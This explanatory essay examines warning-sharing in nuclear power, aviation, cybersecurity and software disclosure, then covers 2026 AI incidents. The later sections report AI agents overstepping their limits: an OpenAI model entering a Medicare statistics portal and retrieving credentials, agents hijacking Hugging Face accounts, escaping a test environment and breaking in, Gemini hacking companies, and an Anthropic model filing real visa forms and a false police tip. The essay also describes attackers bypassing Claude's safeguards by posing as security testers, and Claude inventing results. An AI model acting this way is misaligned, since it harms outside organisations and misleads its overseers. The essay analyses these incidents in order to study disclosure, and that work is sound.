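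Newer companies are less eager to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several others said they might join, and one said it was too early to commit. A start-up owns none of the existing plants, so it has little to lose if an accident elsewhere closes them. But an accident at a start-up could do great damage to the older companies, so they have more to gain than the start-up does if it joins.

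The NRC's chairman has cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason for fewer government inspections. The Peach Bottom case suggests this could be a mistake, since companies may take INPO's private criticism seriously partly because they expect the regulator to step in if they don't.

### Did sharing make flying and nuclear power safer?

Since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, no American reactor has had a comparable one. The Kemeny Commission counted more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States before the accident, adding together the years each reactor had run. American plants have since run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years. If such accidents had continued at a rate of one every 400 reactor-years, about 11 more would have been expected, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 80,000. A single accident is a weak basis for estimating a rate, but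 even if the true rate had been a quarter of that, the chance of none would be only about 6%, so the plants very probably became safer.

It is much harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. After the accident, the NRC also required better instruments, new emergency procedures and more training, and operators everywhere learned from the worldwide news coverage. Safety also became more profitable. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power. By INPO's estimate, even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Plants might have copied one another's better practices to save that money, even if they had not feared an accident.

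Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had by then been an INPO member for more than twenty years. Sharing among companies also does not help if the company that holds a warning will not act on it. The Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart. Its engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not raise its defences before a wave of about that size struck in 2011.

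A strong rival explanation for the fall in crashes like TWA 514 is that the FAA also ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. The president of the Flight Safety Foundation calls such equipment a key contributor to the dramatic fall in fatal accidents. Honeywell introduced a much better version in the 1990s and counted 20 incidents in which the device saved an airliner during its first five years. Honeywell was counting its own product's successes, but each one is an identifiable flight, and nobody has similar figures for ASRS. The FAA's *NTSB Recommendations Relative to TWA Flight 514, December 1, 1974* also lists investigators' requests for clearer charts and a common dictionary of air traffic terms, which directly address the cause of the crash.

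ASRS and INPO therefore provide good evidence that people will share warnings under the right conditions, but weaker evidence about how many accidents this prevents. Some fixes did come from the reports. An alert about confusing taxiway signs, for example, may lead an airport to replace them, but nobody can count the collisions that the new signs prevent.

### Cyber threats, by people and by machine

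A hacking attack on one company hurts the rest of its industry less than an accident at one nuclear plant does, since customers do not abandon every bank when hackers break into one. But the same criminals often try the same method on one bank after another, so a warning from the first can help the rest.

In 1998, President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged industries to set up *information sharing and analysis centres* (ISACs), through which firms in one industry exchange reports of threats. Financial firms opened theirs the following year. A bank that discovers a new fraud sends the details to the centre, whose staff can remove the bank's name before forwarding them. The bank also labels the report with a colour that tells recipients how widely they may share it. Red means only the recipients may see it, and green means they may share it within their industry but not publish it.

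The US government has tried to automate some of this. Since 2016, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its predecessor have run a program called Automated Indicator Sharing. It distributes *indicators*, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a hacker's server.

| | ISAC | Automated Indicator Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Firms in one industry | Government agencies, companies and ISACs |
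| Typical content | Descriptions of attacks, advice and indicators | Indicators that computers can read |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Close to immediate |
| Who pays | Mostly the members | Taxpayers |

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has audited the automated scheme about every two years. DHS OIG (2017) found that the department emphasised speed and volume, and that the data lacked the quality and context defenders needed. A company cannot tell from an internet address alone who is using it, what they want or whether it still matters. DHS OIG (2020) found more participants and more indicators, but recommended getting participants to share more. DHS OIG (2022) found that the number of non-federal participants grew by another 13% in 2019 and 2020, but that CISA made only limited progress on quality.

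The Record reports from a later audit that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The auditors attributed the fall in indicators largely to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The earlier growth in volume was therefore poor evidence that companies had become more willing to share. Companies could receive the feed without contributing to it, and economists expect free-riding under those conditions.

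CISA had also made no organised effort to recruit and keep contributors. In September 2025, days before the law behind the scheme expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had not decided how it would use the system afterwards.

ISACs have some advantages over such a feed. Members know one another, can ask questions about a report and may notice if someone receives warnings but never shares any. But no auditor publishes comparable figures on how many ISAC members contribute, so the government's failures alone don't show that ISACs work better.

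### When the legal protection lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies the antitrust exemption mentioned earlier when they share information about cyber threats. According to Inside Privacy, the act also limits their liability for sharing, exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests and lets them keep their legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of advice from their lawyers. Sharing is voluntary, as it is with ASRS.

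Congress wrote the act to last ten years. It lapsed in autumn 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, before lawmakers renewed it in February with retroactive effect. In September they extended it again, but only until 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

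The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Another short extension is more likely. Congress attached the recent short extensions to temporary government funding bills, and on 5 December a congressman predicted that the next round of funding would run into March (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*).

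The lapses were a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. Companies that already had procedures, contacts and lawyers' approval apparently saw little reason to stop.

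This does not show that the act is useless, because the lapses were short, most people expected Congress to renew the protections, and it eventually did so retroactively. A permanent expiry could have a larger effect, particularly on new sharing arrangements. Industry groups wrote to Congress in July that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups were lobbying for renewal, but a company's lawyers would probably ask about liability before it joined a new scheme.

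Daniel noticed a bigger change on the government's side, where CISA was sending fewer alerts. He attributed this to cuts in staff and funding. Legal protection for companies that send warnings does not help much if the agency receiving them lacks the staff to pass them on.

### Software flaws and deadlines

People who find flaws in software often work for neither the maker nor its customers, and for years they risked legal action by reporting what they found. In 2005 the network company Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a researcher who had shown a conference how to take control of its routers. Many companies now publish an address for reports and promise not to sue people who follow their rules. Since 2022, US prosecutors have also had instructions not to charge researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

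The usual procedure is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, and the maker confirms it and prepares a fix. They then publish the details together, so that users can protect themselves as soon as attackers learn of the problem. If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects many companies, the finder can ask an intermediary such as CERT's coordination centre to contact the makers. The procedure works less well when only some of the companies that need the information are told, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre.

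Like Google, CERT's centre gives makers a deadline, but it is normally only 45 days. Both publish the flaw when the deadline passes, even if no fix is ready. Publishing before a fix is ready could do harm if it happened often, but makers usually finish in time. By Google's own count, makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws its researchers reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

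Google's figures include no comparison group, so makers may simply have become faster at fixing everything. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) offer better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which compared flaws that had become public with flaws that had not. They estimated that disclosure made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Few studies have measured whether an arrangement changes what recipients do with a warning, and not only how many warnings people send.

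China, by contrast, has since September 2021 required companies that learn of a flaw in their products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix exists, or share them with foreigners other than the product's maker.

In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that runs on a large share of the world's servers. He told the American foundation that maintains it, as coordinated disclosure requires. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government too. Other Chinese companies probably learned that they could be punished for the same omission.

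The rule makes withholding from the state riskier, but the state may want the information for attack as well as defence. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry shares the flaws it receives with bodies that include the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that also hacks foreign targets. Companies can rarely fix a flaw within two days, so the service could learn of it while users are still exposed. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how often it uses flaws reported this way.

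Other governments are also tempted to keep software flaws secret so they can use them. The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and told Microsoft about it only in early 2017, after someone stole the agency's hacking tool. Microsoft released a fix that March, but in May criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry attack to hundreds of thousands of computers that had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals. The US government has a formal process for deciding which of the flaws it finds to reveal, but it does not require companies to report to it all the flaws they find.

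Starting in September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting it. This limits how much a dishonest official or a hacker could learn from the reports, but it also means the authorities don't hear about a flaw until attackers have started to use it.

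## What happened when AI developers had incidents to report in 2026?

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The models were working as *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Like AECL after the first Therac-25 overdose, such a developer has a warning about something its own product did. It may also be the only one that knows its product was responsible, since an organisation that notices an intruder often cannot tell who sent it.

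### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case comes from Australia, where the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it to parliament on 23 November. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, puts them in order.

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's statement at length. According to the statement, OpenAI gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, and between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June it got into a non-public part of a statistics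 portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

It was still 18 June in the United States, the date most reports give. KBIA's wire story, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, gives 18 July, which is a month too late. The portal held totals, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, later called the information "not particularly sensitive".

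Nobody noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI found it while searching old training and test runs, after its agents had broken into another company in July. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI's security team had written the incident up internally by 12 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person. The breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. The omission is easier to excuse if nobody had told Altman, but that would mean OpenAI had gone three weeks without telling its chief executive about a breach that concerned the government he was about to meet.

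OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, through a public address for reporting security flaws. The email had five paragraphs and ended with "Best". In it, OpenAI said that one of its models had found a vulnerability, read parts of some internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the opening sentence, which referred to "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". A busy reader could have taken this for an ordinary tip from a security researcher.

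Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its security staff found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. On Monday they began testing whether the flaw was real, while work to secure the system was under way. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, learned of it on 17 September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

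Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day. OpenAI had offered a briefing twelve days earlier. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

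### Whose delay was it?

The news took 92 days to travel from the portal to the prime minister's office.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | 19 June – 12 August | 54 | OpenAI and Services Australia |
| Discovery to email | 12 August – 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 – 11 September | 1 | Both |
| Reading to confirmation | 11 – 15 September | 4 | Services Australia |
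| Confirmation to prime minister's office | 15 – 19 September | 4 | Australian agencies |

For the first 54 days there was no warning to withhold, because neither OpenAI nor the portal's owner had detected anything. OpenAI was responsible for what its model did, but the portal's owner also had a chance to notice the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had missed it. After OpenAI knew, there were 38 days of avoidable delay, of which OpenAI accounted for 29 and the government for nine.

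Much of the anger was about OpenAI's use of a public inbox, which Albanese called an unacceptable way to notify the government, but OpenAI lost far more time by waiting to send the email. Phoning the national coordinator on 10 September would have saved at most nine days, whereas sending the same email to the same inbox on 12 August would have saved 29.

The inbox was also a reasonable place to start, since Services Australia had set it up for reports of security flaws and the people who read it could get the portal repaired. But OpenAI, unlike most people who write to such an address, could also reach a minister. It should have contacted both, because the technicians needed to know about the flaw and the government needed to know that a foreign company's AI system had been inside one of its servers.

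Services Australia spent some of the nine days on useful work. An agency should check a surprising claim from outside, and Services Australia's own testers did so within two working days of starting. The agency was slower to ask the one organisation that had records of what the agent had done. The delay in passing the warning on may have mattered more than the delay in repairing the portal, because OpenAI's models had also been active on three other Australian agencies' websites, and the national coordinator was better placed than Services Australia to warn other agencies.

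Those three agencies instead depended on OpenAI to notify them. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, New South Wales's crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the news broke in Australia. Agents had tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. OpenAI said this activity did not meet its thresholds for disclosure, because the information the agents retrieved seemed to be public. But the failed attempt was a near miss, and the institute could have used the warning to check its defences.

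The government also worried about timing, and its staff asked in the tabled messages whether OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. By then the government had information that the public did not, and it did not release it until two weeks after the email arrived.

### Was an unfinished investigation a good reason to wait?

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

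A company would want to be sure before saying that its own model had broken into a government server, and OpenAI did have something to investigate. It was searching through billions of runs, and even after the announcement, outsiders disagreed about what had happened. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, examined old versions of the portal and suggested that some of the agent's activity might have been ordinary use that the site allowed. Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, told the outlet that it was unclear whether the incident counted as a hack.

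But to protect itself, Services Australia only needed to know that the portal might have a flaw, and where. Until someone fixed the flaw, other people could have found it too. If the chance of that was 1% a day, which is only an illustrative guess, the chance over the 29 days of silence would have been about 25%.

Despite the delay, the notice was inaccurate. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that let people into a system. Less than three weeks later, the company said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Either the investigation was still incomplete on 10 September, or the email left out something important. If the investigation was incomplete, OpenAI could have sent a partial notice on time instead of a month late. Israel's privacy regulator had already rejected an incomplete investigation as a defence for late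 notice when the insurer Menora offered it.

OpenAI came to accept that a first report can be partial. On 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". A member of parliament asked whether staff had used AI to write the September email. Kwon said he did not think so but promised to check. The Guardian later reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, and that people had reviewed and sent the email.

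OpenAI also deserves some credit for reporting the breach. Australia had not noticed it in almost three months and might never have. In the earlier model of a government deciding whether to report an outbreak, a low chance of discovery makes silence attractive. But OpenAI may have thought discovery fairly likely, because by September outside researchers were finding other traces of its agents.

### Hugging Face and the missing culprit

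A break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for other developers, led OpenAI to search its old runs. Hugging Face knew about the attack long before the company responsible did. In a Reuters story on 24 July, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reconstructed the events from interviews with Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any when the reporters asked.

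| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent in an OpenAI cybersecurity test tries to leave its isolated environment |
| 11 – 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that "an autonomous AI agent system" hacked it |
| 18 – 19 | OpenAI staff find clues in their own logs |
| About 20 | The two companies first speak about it |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had contained the threat and called the FBI. OpenAI was too late to give a useful warning about the attack, but it could explain who was behind it. The companies spoke within a day or two of staff finding the clues in the logs, whereas OpenAI later waited weeks to contact Services Australia.

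The failure was in detection. Four people familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, and that the tests produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Some staff had noticed strange behaviour by OpenAI's models before the attack, but Reuters could not establish whether the behaviour was connected to it.

Hugging Face also apparently did not know whose agent had attacked it, so it could not contact the company responsible. A private report to the FBI would have reached OpenAI only if investigators had traced the agent or asked the right developer. According to two of Reuters' sources, OpenAI realised its own agent was to blame only after Hugging Face published its blog post. When someone with a warning does not know who needs it, publishing it may be the quickest way to reach them. Firms could also send such reports to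 every frontier developer through an intermediary, if one existed whose alerts they all trusted and monitored.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site much earlier, from 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had described one part of this activity in its August report on the breach. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing was more extensive than the report described, but they saw no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI said it had disclosed the May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

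Wiedermann-Moeller thinks that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack, and OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight probably makes the May activity look clearer than it was. OpenAI had an enormous number of runs to watch, and nobody has published how many equally odd events led to no harm. But an agent using a stranger's account on a live website is fairly unambiguous. If someone at OpenAI had seen it, they could have known to tell Hugging Face without predicting the July attack.

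Outsiders found other incidents before OpenAI did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their agents' role in an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after the Nightingale Collective, a safety group, discovered it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified attempts in late May to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a statistics site called Data USA. Both attempts seem to have failed, and OpenAI said it had already contacted both organisations.

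A company cannot withhold an incident it doesn't know about, but it can refuse to discuss the incidents it does know about. After the Hugging Face breach, Congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether there had been similar cases. According to Fortune (2026), Ryan said the company refused to answer. If OpenAI refused after mid-August, it already knew about the Medicare incident.

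### Gemini, visa forms and a false police tip

Like OpenAI, Google had incidents to report. Its model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment.

However, the three companies needed to know more urgently than the public did, so that they could change passwords and look for damage. Most other people could do little with the news. If Google told the companies promptly, its public silence was mainly a failure of openness. Other developers would still have benefited from a quick account, because they might have been using the same laboratory or similar tests.

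Anthropic's best-known incident was stranger and less harmful. Its staff had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October, along with other unintended actions by its models.

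This was better than waiting for a newspaper, but the first applications were about five months old when the public heard of them. In another case from the same disclosure, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before the company knew about the tip.

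At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have notified the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner". The Philadelphia dates are roughly consistent with that promise, but they also show that a developer can notify people within days of discovering an incident and still be months late. In both the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, faster detection would have saved more time than faster notification.

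Anthropic may also have had selfish reasons to be open. After July, people knew that AI companies were searching their records for incidents. As in Dye's model, this made silence more suspicious and admitting to something minor more attractive. A company that reports first can also describe the incident in its own words. Neither motive makes the report less useful to the State Department.

The law gave the companies little guidance, because most reporting rules cover only the most serious incidents. Honest reporting also carried legal risk, as it does for any maker of a faulty product. Hoefer points out that an honest report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. Australia's taskforce was considering whether OpenAI's agent had broken the law, and OpenAI was the main source of evidence about the agent.

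### What investors hear

US securities law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about important risks and events, and a false or misleading filing can lead to penalties and lawsuits. A study in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* checked such filings for 307 AI incidents and found that companies had disclosed only seven, or about 2%.

This very low share does not mean that companies unlawfully hid the other 300. The test in securities law is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A chatbot error can seriously hurt one customer without affecting the profits of a trillion-dollar company. An incident at a small firm is therefore more likely to appear in a filing than the same incident at a large one, although the large firm's product may reach far more people.

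Filings are therefore a poor way to warn anyone except investors, though they might reveal incidents that a company had kept from everyone else if those were expensive enough. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October, and Reuters reported in July that OpenAI was preparing for a possible one. Listing could make both companies disclose more to investors, but it could also make their lawyers more careful about what engineers write down and share, especially during an offering.

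### Secrets that could help a rival or an attacker

Some information about AI could be dangerous to share even if it embarrassed nobody. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had been given access to Anthropic's internal data, published an assessment of how quickly the company's research was speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

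Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, because if the danger is that AI is improving too fast for people to make it safe, a warning that helps rivals go faster makes the danger worse. A water company doesn't face this problem when it publishes a pump's faulty readings, since doing so won't cause more pumps to fail.

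A company that only wanted to keep a commercial lead could give the same explanation, and in this case both motives call for the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by looking at what is missing. They have to rely on METR's statement that it saw the evidence and that the evidence supports the published estimate, much as a government that receives a tip without its sources has to rely on the intelligence service that sent it. METR did show some independence by concluding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers of that report could not have discovered without someone who had seen the internal data.

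So the redactions withheld evidence, but readers still received the warning. If they trust METR, they lost much less than they would have if nothing had been published. Anthropic could make readers less dependent on METR by showing the full evidence to a second evaluator, or to a government body that does not compete with Anthropic.

The strongest case for secrecy concerns cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. OpenAI and Anthropic used AI to help find weaknesses in it and told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new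 attacks. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

As with Meltdown and Spectre, a detailed warning could show attackers what to exploit before anyone has a defence. Changing the cryptography in banks, phones and government systems also takes years, far longer than an ordinary software update. An embarrassed company would have had little reason to tell the government or to announce that the findings existed.

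But secrecy is safe only while nobody else makes the same discovery, and AI makes it more likely that somebody will. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with human experts, had taken weeks to find two weaknesses in an old form of a widely used encryption system. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

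The choice of first recipient is also awkward, because the National Security Agency both helps protect American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret for years. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in India depends on much of the same mathematics and has no way to know whether the agency will pass on what it needs. The companies could give such users some assurance by setting a publication date, or by letting independent cryptographers from several countries check the findings and decide who else has to prepare.

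## Who is believed when the warning is about AI?

Outsiders depend heavily on the company that built a new AI model to tell them how dangerous it is. The company can run the model without its safeguards, search its logs and see who is misusing it. It also sells the model, competes with other developers and lobbies on the laws that govern the industry. Its warning may be candid, but it may also be meant to advertise the model by implying that it is powerful, or to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

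In one version of the advertising theory, from Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), talk of danger helps a few companies raise money by implying that only they can build AI safely, but it also frightens consumers. Rivals make the same accusation. In April 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated a warning about mass unemployment just after his company announced a model too powerful for general release. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

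Doubt about a company's motive can remove most of its warning's effect, even if nobody doubts the company's competence. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A candid company would warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. A company that wants attention would warn 90% of the time either way. A warning from a company known to be candid raises the minister's estimate to 69%. If the minister thinks the company is equally likely to be either kind, the same warning raises the estimate to only 31%.

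### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, who got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. A handful of their intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, closed the accounts and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

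The claim that drew the most attention was that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic also pointed to the operation's pace, which at times reached several requests a second, faster than any human could type. But it did not explain how it had calculated the percentage, which could vary a lot depending on whether one counts commands, hours or decisions. In the example, the human contributed at most 14% of the working time but made the decision to attack.

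Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and the report contained no technical indicators of the attacks, CyberScoop reported. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed it as marketing, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A security consultant quoted in The Stack called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Toby Murray made the most practical objection in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same hackers had attacked them. American and allied agencies had recently published detailed indicators for a different Chinese campaign.

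Murray is right, but indicators would have settled only part of the dispute. They could have confirmed the intrusions and helped find more victims, but the evidence of how much of the work Claude did is in Anthropic's own logs. The company could have let an outside investigator read those logs and publish a conclusion.

Parts of the report also fit poorly with the marketing theory. Anthropic admitted that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, which an advertiser would probably have left out. But the report ends by recommending that security teams use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence.

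Later events made the general warning more believable without confirming the figure. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described semi-autonomous attacks by state-backed hackers as real incidents. If the 2026 edition relied on Anthropic's account, though, it was not an independent source. Another report on misuse, published in September 2026, also came from Anthropic. The catalogue Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 labelled groups or operations for that report.

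The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of AI-run attacks, because the victim detected it independently and OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, admitted that its agents were responsible. This made such attacks hard to dismiss as one company's invention. But the break-in involved newer models, so it isn't evidence of what Claude did in 2025, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to have verified the 80–90% figure.

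### Was Claude Mythos Preview overhyped?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company released it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could fix their software before others had such a model. Giving up sales made the warning more credible, but the restriction kept most sceptics from testing the claim.

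In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" and that it was unclear what role humans had played in finding the flaws. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had made a video about the model's importance, later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

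Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a "step up" over earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine from these tests whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Both sides could therefore cite the evaluation as support.

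*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separated claims that most people in the debate had conflated.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Evidence by June 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Better at exploiting known flaws | About 7 months ahead of the trend, across some fifteen tests | The lead could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months |
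| Better at finding flaws | Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May | Spending on the search also rose sharply |
| Better at telling real flaws from false ones | Favourable accounts from curl and Cloudflare | Few organisations had reported |

Epoch AI found two reasons why some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Glasswing participants received. Other tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. A gap between the models then appeared in the AI Security Institute's results for the stronger version and in new, harder tests. This part of the dispute had little to do with motive and was about facts that outsiders could check once they knew which version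 they were discussing.

The sceptics had a stronger case about the model's ability to find flaws. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might also have found many flaws with that much funding. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. At curl, whose team had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But curl is unusually well checked, and in September an Anthropic researcher found the high-severity curl flaw described earlier.

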